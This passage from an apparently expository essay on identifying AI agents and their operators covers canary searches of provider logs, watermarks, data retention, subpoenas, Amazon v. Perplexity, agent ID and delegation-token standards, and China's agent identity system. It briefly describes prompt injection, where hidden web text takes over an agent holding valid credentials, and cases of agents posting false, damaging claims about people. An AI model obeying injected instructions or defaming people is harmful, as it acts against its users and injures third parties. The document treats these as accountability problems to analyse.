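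The problem gets worse if the provider compares accounts rather than sessions, as it would have to if the first session ended before the second round began. A company running 500 of the 10,000 sessions would have seven or eight chance matches per round on average, so it would almost certainly appear on both lists.

Ranking the matches by how many of the planted properties they show should help, since the true session ought to show more than most innocent ones. But Chocron and colleagues measured only whether sessions passed the threshold, so it is hard to say how much ranking would help. A second round might work better with an exact code, because a session that happens to resemble the planted conversation is unlikely to contain the same random string.

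Searching for an exact code can also lead to the wrong account. If the abuse team posts its code in a public thread, any forum member who asks an AI assistant to summarise the thread will also send the code to a provider. The search would then find an exact match in a bystander's account. Sending the code to Marla Quill in a private message avoids this.

### Why watermarks and fingerprints usually stop at the model

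Two better-known techniques analyse the agent's text. One is the text watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider adds while its model is writing. In the most common design, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Anyone with the key can count the green words, and a text with far more of them than chance would produce probably came from that model. But if the provider uses one key for all its customers, the count doesn't identify which customer generated the text.

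A model fingerprint is a characteristic way of responding. An investigator can look for one by asking an agent chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes one that identifies both the model and the version inside an application. A claimant could use it to learn which provider to ask, which would help when an operator switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun's did. The method could not identify one customer among the many who use the same version.

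A provider could give each customer a different watermark, so Chocron and colleagues' conclusion that a watermark can at best prove which model wrote a text is too strong as a general claim. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark that can carry a user's ID and the time of writing. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports experiments in which a similar method picked the right user out of 100,000 half of the time when nobody had tampered with the text. The method wrongly flagged about one unmarked text in a million. The error that would matter most in court is correctly detecting a watermark but naming the wrong user, which the same work calls a "false accusation".

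A personal watermark would have been well suited to tracing the attack on Shambaugh, since investigators can read it long after the agent has stopped and without any log of its prompts. But the provider would have to mark every customer's text in advance, including the great majority who will never harm anyone. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends encrypting or anonymising the embedded identifiers for privacy, and warns against relying on a watermark alone in high-stakes cases because editing can disturb it. An agent that overloads a server with requests may also publish no text that could carry a watermark.

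### Whether there is a log to search

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run on a downloaded model, since no provider has a log of them. They argue that even malicious operators tend to rent models, which are easier to use and more capable than downloaded ones.

A provider that has a log may not keep it for long. By default, OpenAI stores prompts and replies for up to 30 days when customers connect their own software to its models. Anthropic also deletes them within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but may keep them for up to two years if its safety systems flag a breach of its usage policy. Those systems could easily miss a politely worded lie about a shopkeeper. If the provider whose model was used in the attack on Shambaugh had a 30-day limit and flagged nothing, it had deleted its record of the session by about 13 March 2026.

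Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that, for their most advanced models, Anthropic required 30 days of retention while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's interactions and report to OpenAI only the type of activity they find. The text stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with a key only the customer has.

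The contrast has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a 30-day minimum for its Fable and Mythos models, but Anthropic now gives some eligible customers a temporary exemption for Fable and is introducing customer-controlled storage. Under either company's arrangement, a search after the event might need the suspected customer's help. A provider could perhaps check requests for a canary as they pass through its servers, which is when OpenAI already runs its automated safety checks, but the authority would have to supply the canary beforehand. A lone harasser is less likely to benefit from these arrangements, because OpenAI has to approve each customer for zero retention.

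Acting early can preserve a log that would otherwise be deleted. OpenAI will preserve a user's data for up to 90 days at a government agency's request, and then for another 90 (OpenAI, 2026). That policy does not cover private claimants, who would need a court order or the provider's voluntary cooperation.

The protocol also depends on providers to build the search, run it honestly and keep it secret from the operator, and Chocron and colleagues assume they will. A provider may hesitate, since it would be helping to expose a paying customer and might produce evidence that its own model did the harm. If an agent uses several providers and one declines to take part, a canary may end up in that provider's log, where nobody will search for it.

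### What a match can support

A list of 150 sessions is good enough for an internal review. The provider's staff can check whether any of them contains Marla Quill's post about stolen handsets. That record would be much stronger evidence than the match that led to it, because it would show the model writing the post for a particular account at a particular time. Suspending all 150 accounts on the match alone would be indefensible. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, log them for audit, and review the result before acting on it. They also want the threshold to reflect the damage a false match would do.

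The provider might not need a canary if it can search its logs for the post itself. OpenAI has apparently done a similar search. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known US federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. The suspected administrator of several child abuse sites had told an undercover agent about particular prompts he gave ChatGPT and the replies he got. Investigators did not know his name, so their warrant asked for the account with those exact exchanges, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn thought a false positive highly unlikely because the replies were long and specific.

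A private claimant needs a subpoena to get the customer's name, and a canary match does not easily meet the usual requirements. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas only through California courts and asks for enough information to identify the account, such as an email address. It warns that it may not be able to find an account from a name, an IP address or a phone number, and that it may reject overly broad requests. The shopkeeper has no email address for the operator, but if an internal review had already singled out one account, her subpoena could refer to that review. A demand for the names behind all 150 sessions would expose at least 149 people who had done nothing to her, and a court should refuse it. Where the law allows, OpenAI also notifies users before disclosing their data, which gives the operator a chance to object.

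The shopkeeper would probably get a name and billing details from the model provider, but not the conversation. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and replies count as the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act, the US statute that protects stored emails. If so, police need a warrant to see them, and the provider should be barred from giving them to private litigants, as it would be with emails. The shopkeeper would then have to get the conversation from the operator.

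A canary search raises a constitutional problem when police request it. Like a geofence warrant, which demands data on every phone near a certain place at a certain time, it begins without a suspect and covers everyone active during a set period. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the US Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain location history from a third party. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant in that case was reasonable. A canary search is less intrusive in one respect, because the provider searches the logs and police see only the matches, but people tell chatbots things that their phone's location would not reveal.

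Pfefferkorn worries about where such requests could lead. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. Governments made 71 requests for OpenAI's data in the second half of 2024, and the counts in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for the first half of 2026 total 794. OpenAI's policy requires each government request to "unambiguously identify" the account, which would exclude a search that returns 150 candidates if applied strictly.

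A semantic match alone is not nearly enough for a judgment against the operator, because a match from the single-round searches above is far more likely to be wrong than right. A log entry containing the post itself could prove, to the civil standard, only that the post came through a particular account.

Someone other than the account holder may have run the agent, such as an employee using the company's account or a thief who copied the secret key that lets software use it. In a 2018 copyright case, a federal appeals court held that a claim was insufficient when the defendant's only link to the infringement was being the registered subscriber of an associated IP address, because several people and devices may be able to use one address (Justia, *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez*, 2018). An AI account usually requires a password or a key, so the inference from account to person is somewhat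 stronger, but a careful defendant would still argue that someone else used the account.

The account may also belong to an intermediary. Many operators reach a model through another company's app, or through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers. The model provider's log may then identify only the intermediary, and the claimant has to search the intermediary's records next. OpenRouter does not use its customers' prompts and replies by default, so it may have little text to search, and the claimant may have to rely on its billing records and the time of the request.

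## Agent identifiers and the Amazon v. Perplexity dispute

A claimant has to search a provider's logs only if the agent carried no identifier. Amazon requires AI agents that use its store to identify themselves, and on 4 November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that did not. The agent is the Assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. When a customer tells it to buy something from Amazon, it clicks through the store's pages in the customer's account.

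Amazon knew who owned each account and which company made the browser, so it did not have to search for an unknown operator. However, it could not easily tell whether a customer or an AI was using an account at a given moment. The courts have had to decide a separate question, which is whether the customer or Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers.

### Why Amazon objected

Amazon's lawyers set out its version of events in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter sent four days before the suit. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing orders for its users through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed. It stopped when Amazon complained and, according to the letter, agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet operating in customers' accounts. According to the complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's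 *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that bypassed it.

Amazon's central accusation is that Comet posed as Google Chrome. Browsers send a short line of text, the user-agent string, with each page request to identify themselves to the site. Comet sent Chrome's string. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents and their safety features, adds that Comet's requests appear to come from the user's home internet address. The agent therefore looked to Amazon like a person shopping with Chrome.

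Amazon's main reason for wanting to know the difference is security. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text on a web page, sometimes invisible to humans, contains instructions for the agent that didn't come from its user. Amazon also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way.

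Perplexity replied in a blog post, *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), that a user's AI assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" and has the same permissions and rights as the user when it visits websites. On this view, Amazon is no more entitled to ask whether a customer is using an AI assistant than whether the customer is using a secretary.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an engineer's analysis that sides mostly with Perplexity, points out that browsers commonly borrow from each other's user-agent strings. Chrome's string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi and Brave mostly send Chrome's because many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. I think this is a good defence of the string but a weaker defence of Perplexity's conduct as a whole. A person still does the clicking in Vivaldi, and compatibility doesn't explain why Perplexity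 released an update within a day of being blocked.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. It sells advertisers prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore. Amazon also demonstrated its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, in April 2025, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*.

### The ruling that the customer enters the store

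Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. Stays kept the order from taking effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), and on 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it.

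To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The appeal depended on whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's computer. When the customer asks for something, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. On the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

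Amazon's lawyer argued that the customer could not be the only one accessing the store, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity. The three judges disagreed, holding that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. They reasoned that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer enters the store by using it. This is close to DeMott's comparison of an electronic agent to a fax machine, although the judges relied on one statute rather than agency law.

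The technical facts don't settle the matter as neatly as either side suggested. Educated Guesswork observes that Perplexity could build a smaller model into the browser, which would let the agent keep shopping without a connection to Perplexity. But a request sent from the customer's computer doesn't prove that the customer directed it, because the company behind an AI browser could send the browser instructions unrelated to what the customer asked for.

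Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter and a technical block. The judges distinguished that case because in Amazon's case the users themselves were accessing the site. They were also wary of Amazon's reading of the CFAA because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, and that reading might have made criminals of ordinary people who use an agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the opinion is narrow. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort.

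Under the ruling, if customers are the ones entering Amazon's store, they may also be the ones breaking its rules. In comments added to McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, and points to a footnote in which the court says that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. He also expects courts to look more closely at what agent suppliers do, since a supplier that does enough may become the legally relevant actor.

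On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and Amazon then had 90 days to ask the US Supreme Court to take the case. The suit continues in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The ruling depended on how data travels between the companies' computers, so a factual error on that point could reopen the CFAA claim.

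### Identifying one agent rather than a product

An honest user-agent string would have identified the software to Amazon as Comet, but it would not have distinguished one Comet session from another, and anyone can copy a string. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with an AI system. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance history of a particular Boeing 747.

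Identifying individual instances is useful because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. One user may have given harmful instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked a single session. If a shop knows only that "a Comet agent" ordered 400 kettles, it can only block every Comet user or none.

In the basic version, the ID consists of a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. It also contains or links to what Chan and colleagues call attributes. They tentatively suggest three:

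- a system card, the document in which a developer describes a system and its test results
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of any instances that created this one, or that it created

The links between instances would help with cases like the one in *How to Count AIs*, where a household assistant made seventeen copies of itself. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that creates helpers with several AI companies and has each of them make scam phone calls. The phone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and the person who started it. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find them anyway by tracing internet addresses, so here the IDs would mostly save time.

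The ID doesn't need to include the user's name. The company that runs the agent can keep a private table matching IDs to accounts and disclose an entry only to someone entitled to it, such as a court. A shop would then know which session it had dealt with and which company to ask about it, without knowing who the user was.

People who use agents have little reason to volunteer any of this, so Chan and colleagues consider who else could create demand for IDs. Governments could require them for large financial transactions, as they already require identity checks for some. Online services could slow down agents without an ID, or let agents with one skip the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Businesses and other people's AI assistants could refuse to deal with unidentified agents. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, spread in a similar way. It became normal without central enforcement,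 partly because browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked it.

### Proving that a user gave permission

Identifying the agent that placed an order does not establish that anyone authorized it to do so. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a way for a user to give an agent limited authority that a third party can check. The third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific user, and that the user has permitted this kind of action.

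Their design extends two widely used protocols, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. Apps use OAuth 2.0 to ask for access to your calendar, and many "sign in with" buttons use OpenID Connect. In both, an identity service checks who the user is and issues a token, which is a small file of data. The service signs the token with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one character of the token, such as a digit in a spending limit, the check fails.

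*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) includes an example token for an email assistant. The token is valid for 24 hours and contains a code for the agent instance, the model and its provider, a code for the user who delegated the task, and the purpose. Its permissions cover reading emails, drafting them and viewing a calendar, but not sending messages, so an email service that checks the token can refuse the agent's attempt to send one.

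South and colleagues contrast this with pasting a credit card number into a chat and asking the agent to stick to a budget. That budget holds only if the model follows the prompt, and the airline or shop never sees it. Both sides can see a limit in a token, and the seller's software can enforce it even when the model fails.

According to Amazon, Comet impersonates the customer by using their logged-in session, so the store's records list only the customer. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an alternative, the "on-behalf-of" token, which lists the user and the agent in separate fields. Keeping such a record is harder when agents delegate tasks to other agents. As of April 2026, no widely used token format recorded each delegation in a form that outsiders could verify.

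### Signed web requests and signed payments

A website also has to verify which agent sent a request. Web Bot Auth, which engineers from Cloudflare and Google brought to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, does this with signatures. The company behind the agent publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its website. The agent signs each request, and the signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A thief who copies a signed request can't use it on another site or after the signature expires. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

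The method suits agents that run on their supplier's servers, because the secret key can stay there. A browser such as Comet sends its requests from the customer's computer, and a key stored there is much easier to extract. Perplexity could keep the key on its own servers and sign each request there, since the Assistant already depends on those servers for instructions. But signing would involve Perplexity more closely in each visit, and its defence rests on the argument that the customer alone is visiting.

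Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It uses verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that others can check without asking the issuer each time. An "intent mandate" records what the user has allowed the agent to buy later, including price limits. A "cart mandate" records the exact goods and total that the user approved. A "payment mandate" shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

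### One purchase and the records it leaves

Suppose the owner of the phone repair shop in the invented case tells a shopping agent to buy twenty batteries for a particular phone, for at most £300. The agent orders twenty batteries that fit a different phone, for £280, and the seller refuses a refund. If everyone involved used the methods above, the purchase would leave these records:

| Step | Record | Who holds it |
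|---|---|---|
| She types her request | The wording of the request, with the time | The agent's supplier, and perhaps the model provider |
| She approves the agent | A token with her account, the agent instance, the £300 limit and an expiry time | The identity service and the seller |
| The agent browses | Signed requests for each page | The seller |
| The agent reads the pages | Screenshots or page text sent to the model | The agent's supplier, if it keeps them |
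| The seller prepares the order | A signed list of goods and prices | The seller, and the agent's supplier |
| She or the agent approves it | A signed mandate | The seller and the payment company |
| The bank pays | The amount, and a note that an agent took part | The bank |

If she says she never authorised the purchase, the seller can produce the token. The token is far better evidence than the company email address that the seller in *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* relied on without success.

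The token permitted any purchase up to £300, so it doesn't help the seller if the dispute is about the wrong batteries. The useful evidence in that dispute is her original request. If she typed the wrong model number, the agent's supplier can use the request to show that the mistake was hers. If her request was clear and the seller's page was accurate, the agent probably misread one of them, and she may have a claim against its supplier, subject to any terms she accepted. Screenshots would matter if the seller's page had contained a hidden instruction to choose the more expensive battery.

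Responsibility for the mistake depends a lot on who approved the final order. If the customer's phone showed her the wrong batteries and she tapped "confirm", she signed for them, and both the seller and the supplier will cite her signature. If the agent bought them under an intent mandate while she was asleep, nobody can say she saw the mistake. Suppliers therefore have a legal reason to ask for confirmation often, whether or not customers read what they are confirming.

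If she had used an agent that impersonates its user, the seller's log would show that a customer signed in with Chrome and bought twenty batteries. She would need the supplier's records to prove that she had not clicked the button herself. Signatures make a record hard to alter unnoticed, but she would still depend on other people's records, because a supplier can delete one that shows its agent at fault.

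### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents come close to this. The 2025 AI Agent Index covered 30 prominent agents and found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI for 21 of them. Seven published stable user-agent strings and the ranges of internet addresses they use, which lets a website check a visitor's claim to be one of them. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and sent requests from home or local addresses. These figures describe what companies document, so they may miss agents that identify themselves without their makers having documented it.

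In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents and asked for comments. It covered how organisations could apply existing standards, such as OAuth, and keep records that tie an agent's actions to a human. The paper was mainly about agents inside companies and other organisations. These cases are easier than those on the open web, because an employer controls both the agents and most of the systems they use, while an online shop controls neither the agent nor the person who sent it.

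The dispute with Perplexity did not persuade other large companies to adopt Amazon's position on agent identification. Meta launched an AI assistant called Muse in September 2026. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that shared details go into secure storage and that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods".

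### When an identifier leads to the wrong party

A signed request identifies the agent's supplier, but a claimant usually wants to identify the user. The supplier can do that if the request also carries an instance ID and the supplier has kept the table that matches IDs to accounts. An instance ID should lead to a single session, whereas a canary search can also match the sessions of innocent users. The claimant would still need a subpoena to get the user's name.

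Nobody keeps such a table for people who run agents on their own computers. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites need for HTTPS. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. An ID issued on similar terms would show that two posts came from the same agent, but the agent's operator could remain anonymous. To identify the operator, someone would have to check a person's identity before issuing the ID, which is one reason governments have taken an interest in registers of agents.

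Credentials can also end up with the wrong person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists theft among the risks of agent IDs, and Chan and colleagues worry that too much trust in IDs could lead to false accusations against people without the money or expertise to defend themselves. They think an ID should not be conclusive evidence in an investigation. Short expiry times reduce the value of a stolen token. Lending is harder to prevent. An agent with good credentials can buy something for an agent without any, just as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager, though the lender risks lasting damage to the ID's reputation.

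Prompt injection is a more serious problem because the attacker needs no credentials. A hidden instruction on a web page can take over an agent that holds a genuine token, and every signature will still be valid. The records will show that the user's own agent did what the attacker wanted, with the user's permission. A spending limit caps the loss, and the supplier's log may reveal the hidden text, but the evidence will initially point to the account holder.

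### Refusing agents without an ID

The obvious objection to all of these schemes is that someone who wants to do harm will not sign up. MJ Rathbun's profile disclosed that Rathbun was an AI agent, but Shambaugh had no link from the agent to a person, and the operator was unlikely to have supplied one voluntarily.

The usual reply is that websites and payment companies can refuse agents that don't identify themselves. If GitHub had accepted code only from agents with a token from a verified person, MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to give a name to someone, abandon the experiment, or disguise the agent as a human. Amazon has tried a form of refusal with Muse. Over a weekend in September, people who used it to shop began to see a notice that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke the terms they had agreed to.

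Refusal works well where every visitor has to present a credential. A bank that accepts instructions only with a valid signature doesn't have to work out who is a bot. An ordinary website doesn't require a credential, so it must first tell agents from humans. Amazon detected Comet, but its block lasted no more than a day. If agents become good enough at disguising themselves, a site can exclude them only by asking all its visitors to prove that they are human. South and colleagues suggest combining delegation tokens with credentials that verify personhood, some of which are designed not to reveal a name. Even so, people who have never used an agent would have to obtain a credential because other people use agents.

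Users would also give up some privacy. Chan and colleagues compare IDs to cookies, because companies that see the same ID in several places can combine what they know about its user. An agent that runs someone's errands for months would leave a detailed record of that person's life. A government could force the supplier to reveal who is behind an ID, or a thief could steal the table linking IDs to users. Using a new ID for each task would make it harder to track users, but also harder for services to recognise an agent that had caused trouble before.

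Requiring agents to identify themselves can harm competition, as Amazon's own letter shows. In it, Amazon demands that Comet identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. An agent that complies with the first demand makes it easy for Amazon to shut it out under the second. Perplexity would have had to identify itself to a company that was developing a rival product and whose advertising it threatened. The Ninth Circuit gave this concern some weight, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Educated Guesswork raises the concern that a site that can demand to know about agents could equally forbid ad blockers and sue the maker of any browser that has one.

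I think these arguments are stronger against letting a store choose its customers' software than against requiring agents to identify themselves. A law could require identification and also bar large stores from turning away identified agents without a good reason, such as a security flaw. Companies like Perplexity would then have less reason to hide their agents. Amazon would presumably object, since it compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and says both should respect a business's decision not to take part.

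Chan and colleagues recommend asking for IDs mainly where an agent can do a lot of damage, such as when it moves large sums of money or contacts people, and letting unidentified agents keep using services under tighter limits. This policy would cover an agent that messages strangers, and might cover one that posts about them on a forum. But an operator like MJ Rathbun's could still decline the ID and accept the limits, and a single post would be well within them.

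## Registering who stands behind an agent: China's identity system and two American proposals

China has built a system that checks who runs an agent before issuing it an ID, and discloses the operator's name only to the state. In the United States, a Senate bill would register the companies that supply agents to consumers. Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through a new kind of company with registered human owners.

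### One name in two halves

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the Chinese system, and it comes from people who are building it. The paper describes the system's design, its weak points and the arguments for it. Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that runs it. The co-authors work for three Chinese bodies that take part in it. They make most of the criticisms below themselves, but outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the system, so readers have to trust their description.

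Most schemes for making agents accountable reveal the owner's identity to a business, such as the platform or the seller. But according to He and colleagues, people who run agents have good reason not to give their names to every website, because platforms have often exploited what they know about their users. Their system ties an agent to a verified person without revealing that person's identity to any business.

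Suppose the man who runs Marla Quill lived in China and wanted to register her. He would go through four steps:

1. He opens an application from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. It sends him to the national online identity service, which the Ministry of Public Security runs. The ministry's service checks his face and his identity, then tells SIC only that he is a real, verified person and gives it a reference number for him.
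2. SIC issues him a code that stands for him without naming him. He never has to repeat these first two steps.
3. He installs a connector program from SIC on his own computer. Marla Quill gets a pair of keys. The secret key stays with the agent, and the public key goes to SIC.
4. SIC issues a verifiable credential that links the public key to his code. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, gives Marla Quill a readable address that looks like an email address.

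SIC always receives the same reference number for this man, but any other organisation would receive a different one, so two organisations cannot find the people they have in common by comparing numbers. The number appears in none of the credentials. SIC can match Marla Quill's address to the number but does not know the man's name, and the ministry can match the number to his name but has no record of Marla Quill.

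If a company runs the agent, the check uses China's register of organisations instead. He et al. say little about this case because company registrations are largely public.

The identity service is older than the agent system and has its own legal basis, the Ministry of Public Security's measures *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), in force since 15 July 2025. People had downloaded its app more than 16 million times by the launch, according to TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025). Using it is voluntary, though critics saw it as a means of government control, according to Lemos's *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025). The service can also return full names to specially authorised government agencies, but SIC's application uses the anonymous mode, which He and colleagues describe as their own choice.

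### From a post to a person

When Marla Quill contacts the forum, the forum can require proof that a verified person stands behind her. The connector uses the credential to produce a new proof for that one call. The forum checks the proof, which shows that the agent has a verified principal but not who that principal is, and keeps a record. If SIC has revoked the credential, the next call fails.

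The designers could have asked for a proof once per session or for every message. More frequent proofs give better evidence but make the agent easier to track. Marla Quill's address is the same everywhere, so services that pooled their records could reconstruct much of what she did, though they would not learn her operator's name. If she mostly booked appointments for one household, the bookings might identify that household.

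The shopkeeper finds the post about stolen handsets. She cannot ask SIC or the ministry for a name, because only judicial and law enforcement authorities may start a trace. If one of them takes up her complaint, it can use the forum's record to connect the post to Marla Quill's address. It then orders SIC to disclose the reference number for that address, and the ministry to disclose the name behind the number. Only the authority can link the name to the agent, because SIC never learns the name and the ministry never learns which agent the request was about.

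This is a much better result than a canary search would give her, because one record leads to one agent and one registered person instead of a list of 150 candidates. However, the record proves that Marla Quill called the forum at a certain time, but not necessarily what she wrote. He and colleagues had not settled whether each message would also carry a signature. Here, the forum's own log should connect the call to the post.

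It is less clear that any authority would run a trace for her. He and colleagues justify the system by its use in cases of fraud, tort and breach of contract. They point out that someone can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation doesn't compensate anyone either, and preventive controls always miss something. But they also warn that tracing powers could grow over time, and their example is a spread from serious crime to "civil disputes", which would include a shopkeeper's libel claim. If the state kept tracing as narrow as that warning implies, the system wouldn't help her. If it opened tracing to every private claimant, the privacy of people who run agents would depend on how carefully courts screened the requests.

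She would also have to rely on the Chinese authorities if she lived abroad. The system has no arrangement for recognising foreign requests, and He and colleagues argue that countries with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from countries without them unless the request meets the standards of the country receiving it. They predict that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries.

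### When a trace leads nowhere useful

No Chinese law required anyone to register an agent with this system when He and colleagues wrote, and a service may accept agents without a credential. The pressure to join therefore depends on how many services demand a credential. The records cover only calls that carry a proof or a signature, so if an agent does harm in some other way, investigators must rely on ordinary evidence.

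He and colleagues write that a person who never links an agent "is not responsible for it". That correctly describes the register, but it would be a poor rule of liability because it would reward operators who avoid registering. A court that identified the operator by other means would have no reason to excuse them.

A trace can also lead to the wrong person. A scammer can pay or threaten someone else into passing the face check, and the authority will then find a verified person who did not run the agent and may have no money. In the terms used by He and colleagues, that person is a straw principal. They note that every system of real-name registration has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect the same here. Their design makes the fraud easier because one face check is enough to register any number of agents. Requiring a new check for each agent would take more of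 honest users' time, but the fraudster would have to go back to the straw principal for every agent.

When an agent starts helpers that share its connector, they also share its keys, so the records cannot show which of them acted. This hardly matters if the shopkeeper only wants to know whom to sue, because all of them belong to the same person. But it could weaken her case on fault, because she may need to show that one particular helper had permission to post without review, and a record that identifies only the group will not establish that.

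Hiding operators' identities from businesses also makes it harder for the businesses to keep out people who have caused trouble before. If the forum bans Marla Quill, her operator can register a new agent and return, and the forum cannot tell that it is the same man.

### A split inside one state

Identity escrow, an old idea in cryptography, means holding someone's identity in reserve and revealing it only under set conditions. Some versions enforce those conditions mathematically. For instance, five bodies might each hold part of a key, and recovering a name would require at least three of them to combine their parts. The Chinese system has no mathematical protection of this kind. SIC and the ministry keep separate records because their rules require it, and they disclose them when they receive a valid legal order, but nothing technical would stop them from complying with an improper one.

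The split does protect against some threats. A thief who copied SIC's database, which lists agents without names, could not tell who was behind them. Neither could a curious ministry official looking through the names, because the ministry's records don't list the agents. No business holds data that would let a hacker, or a private litigant with a subpoena, identify who is behind an agent.

It gives no protection against a government that orders both bodies to cooperate, which the Chinese state can lawfully do. Abuse would also be hard to notice. The system does not tell operators when they are traced. Each body may log its own half of a trace, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to see who was traced and why, because combining them would reveal the names. SIC can also see that ten agents belong to the same unnamed person and build a profile of that person, and a single order to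 the ministry would add the name.

SIC can also block a person's reference number at the request of authorised government agencies. Services that check credentials will then reject all of that person's agents, which could stop a fraudster quickly. But He and colleagues say it is still undecided which agencies may request a block and whether the person can appeal.

They concede that a mathematical lock would resist abuse better. They didn't build one because it would have required re-engineering the national identity service, and they add that the state would in practice choose the key holders anyway. The other alternative is to let users control their own identity data, as the European Union's digital wallet does, but a user who has done wrong can then refuse to disclose anything.

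Their test for choosing between these designs is whether the people running agents have more reason to fear companies or the state. Escrow with the state makes sense if companies are the greater threat, but if the state is, escrow gives it exactly the power it should not have. Where courts don't credibly constrain the tracing authority, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to say whether China passes, saying this needs legal analysis beyond their expertise. Given who employs them, their silence is not reassuring, and whether China passes matters more than any engineering detail.

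### What is binding in China

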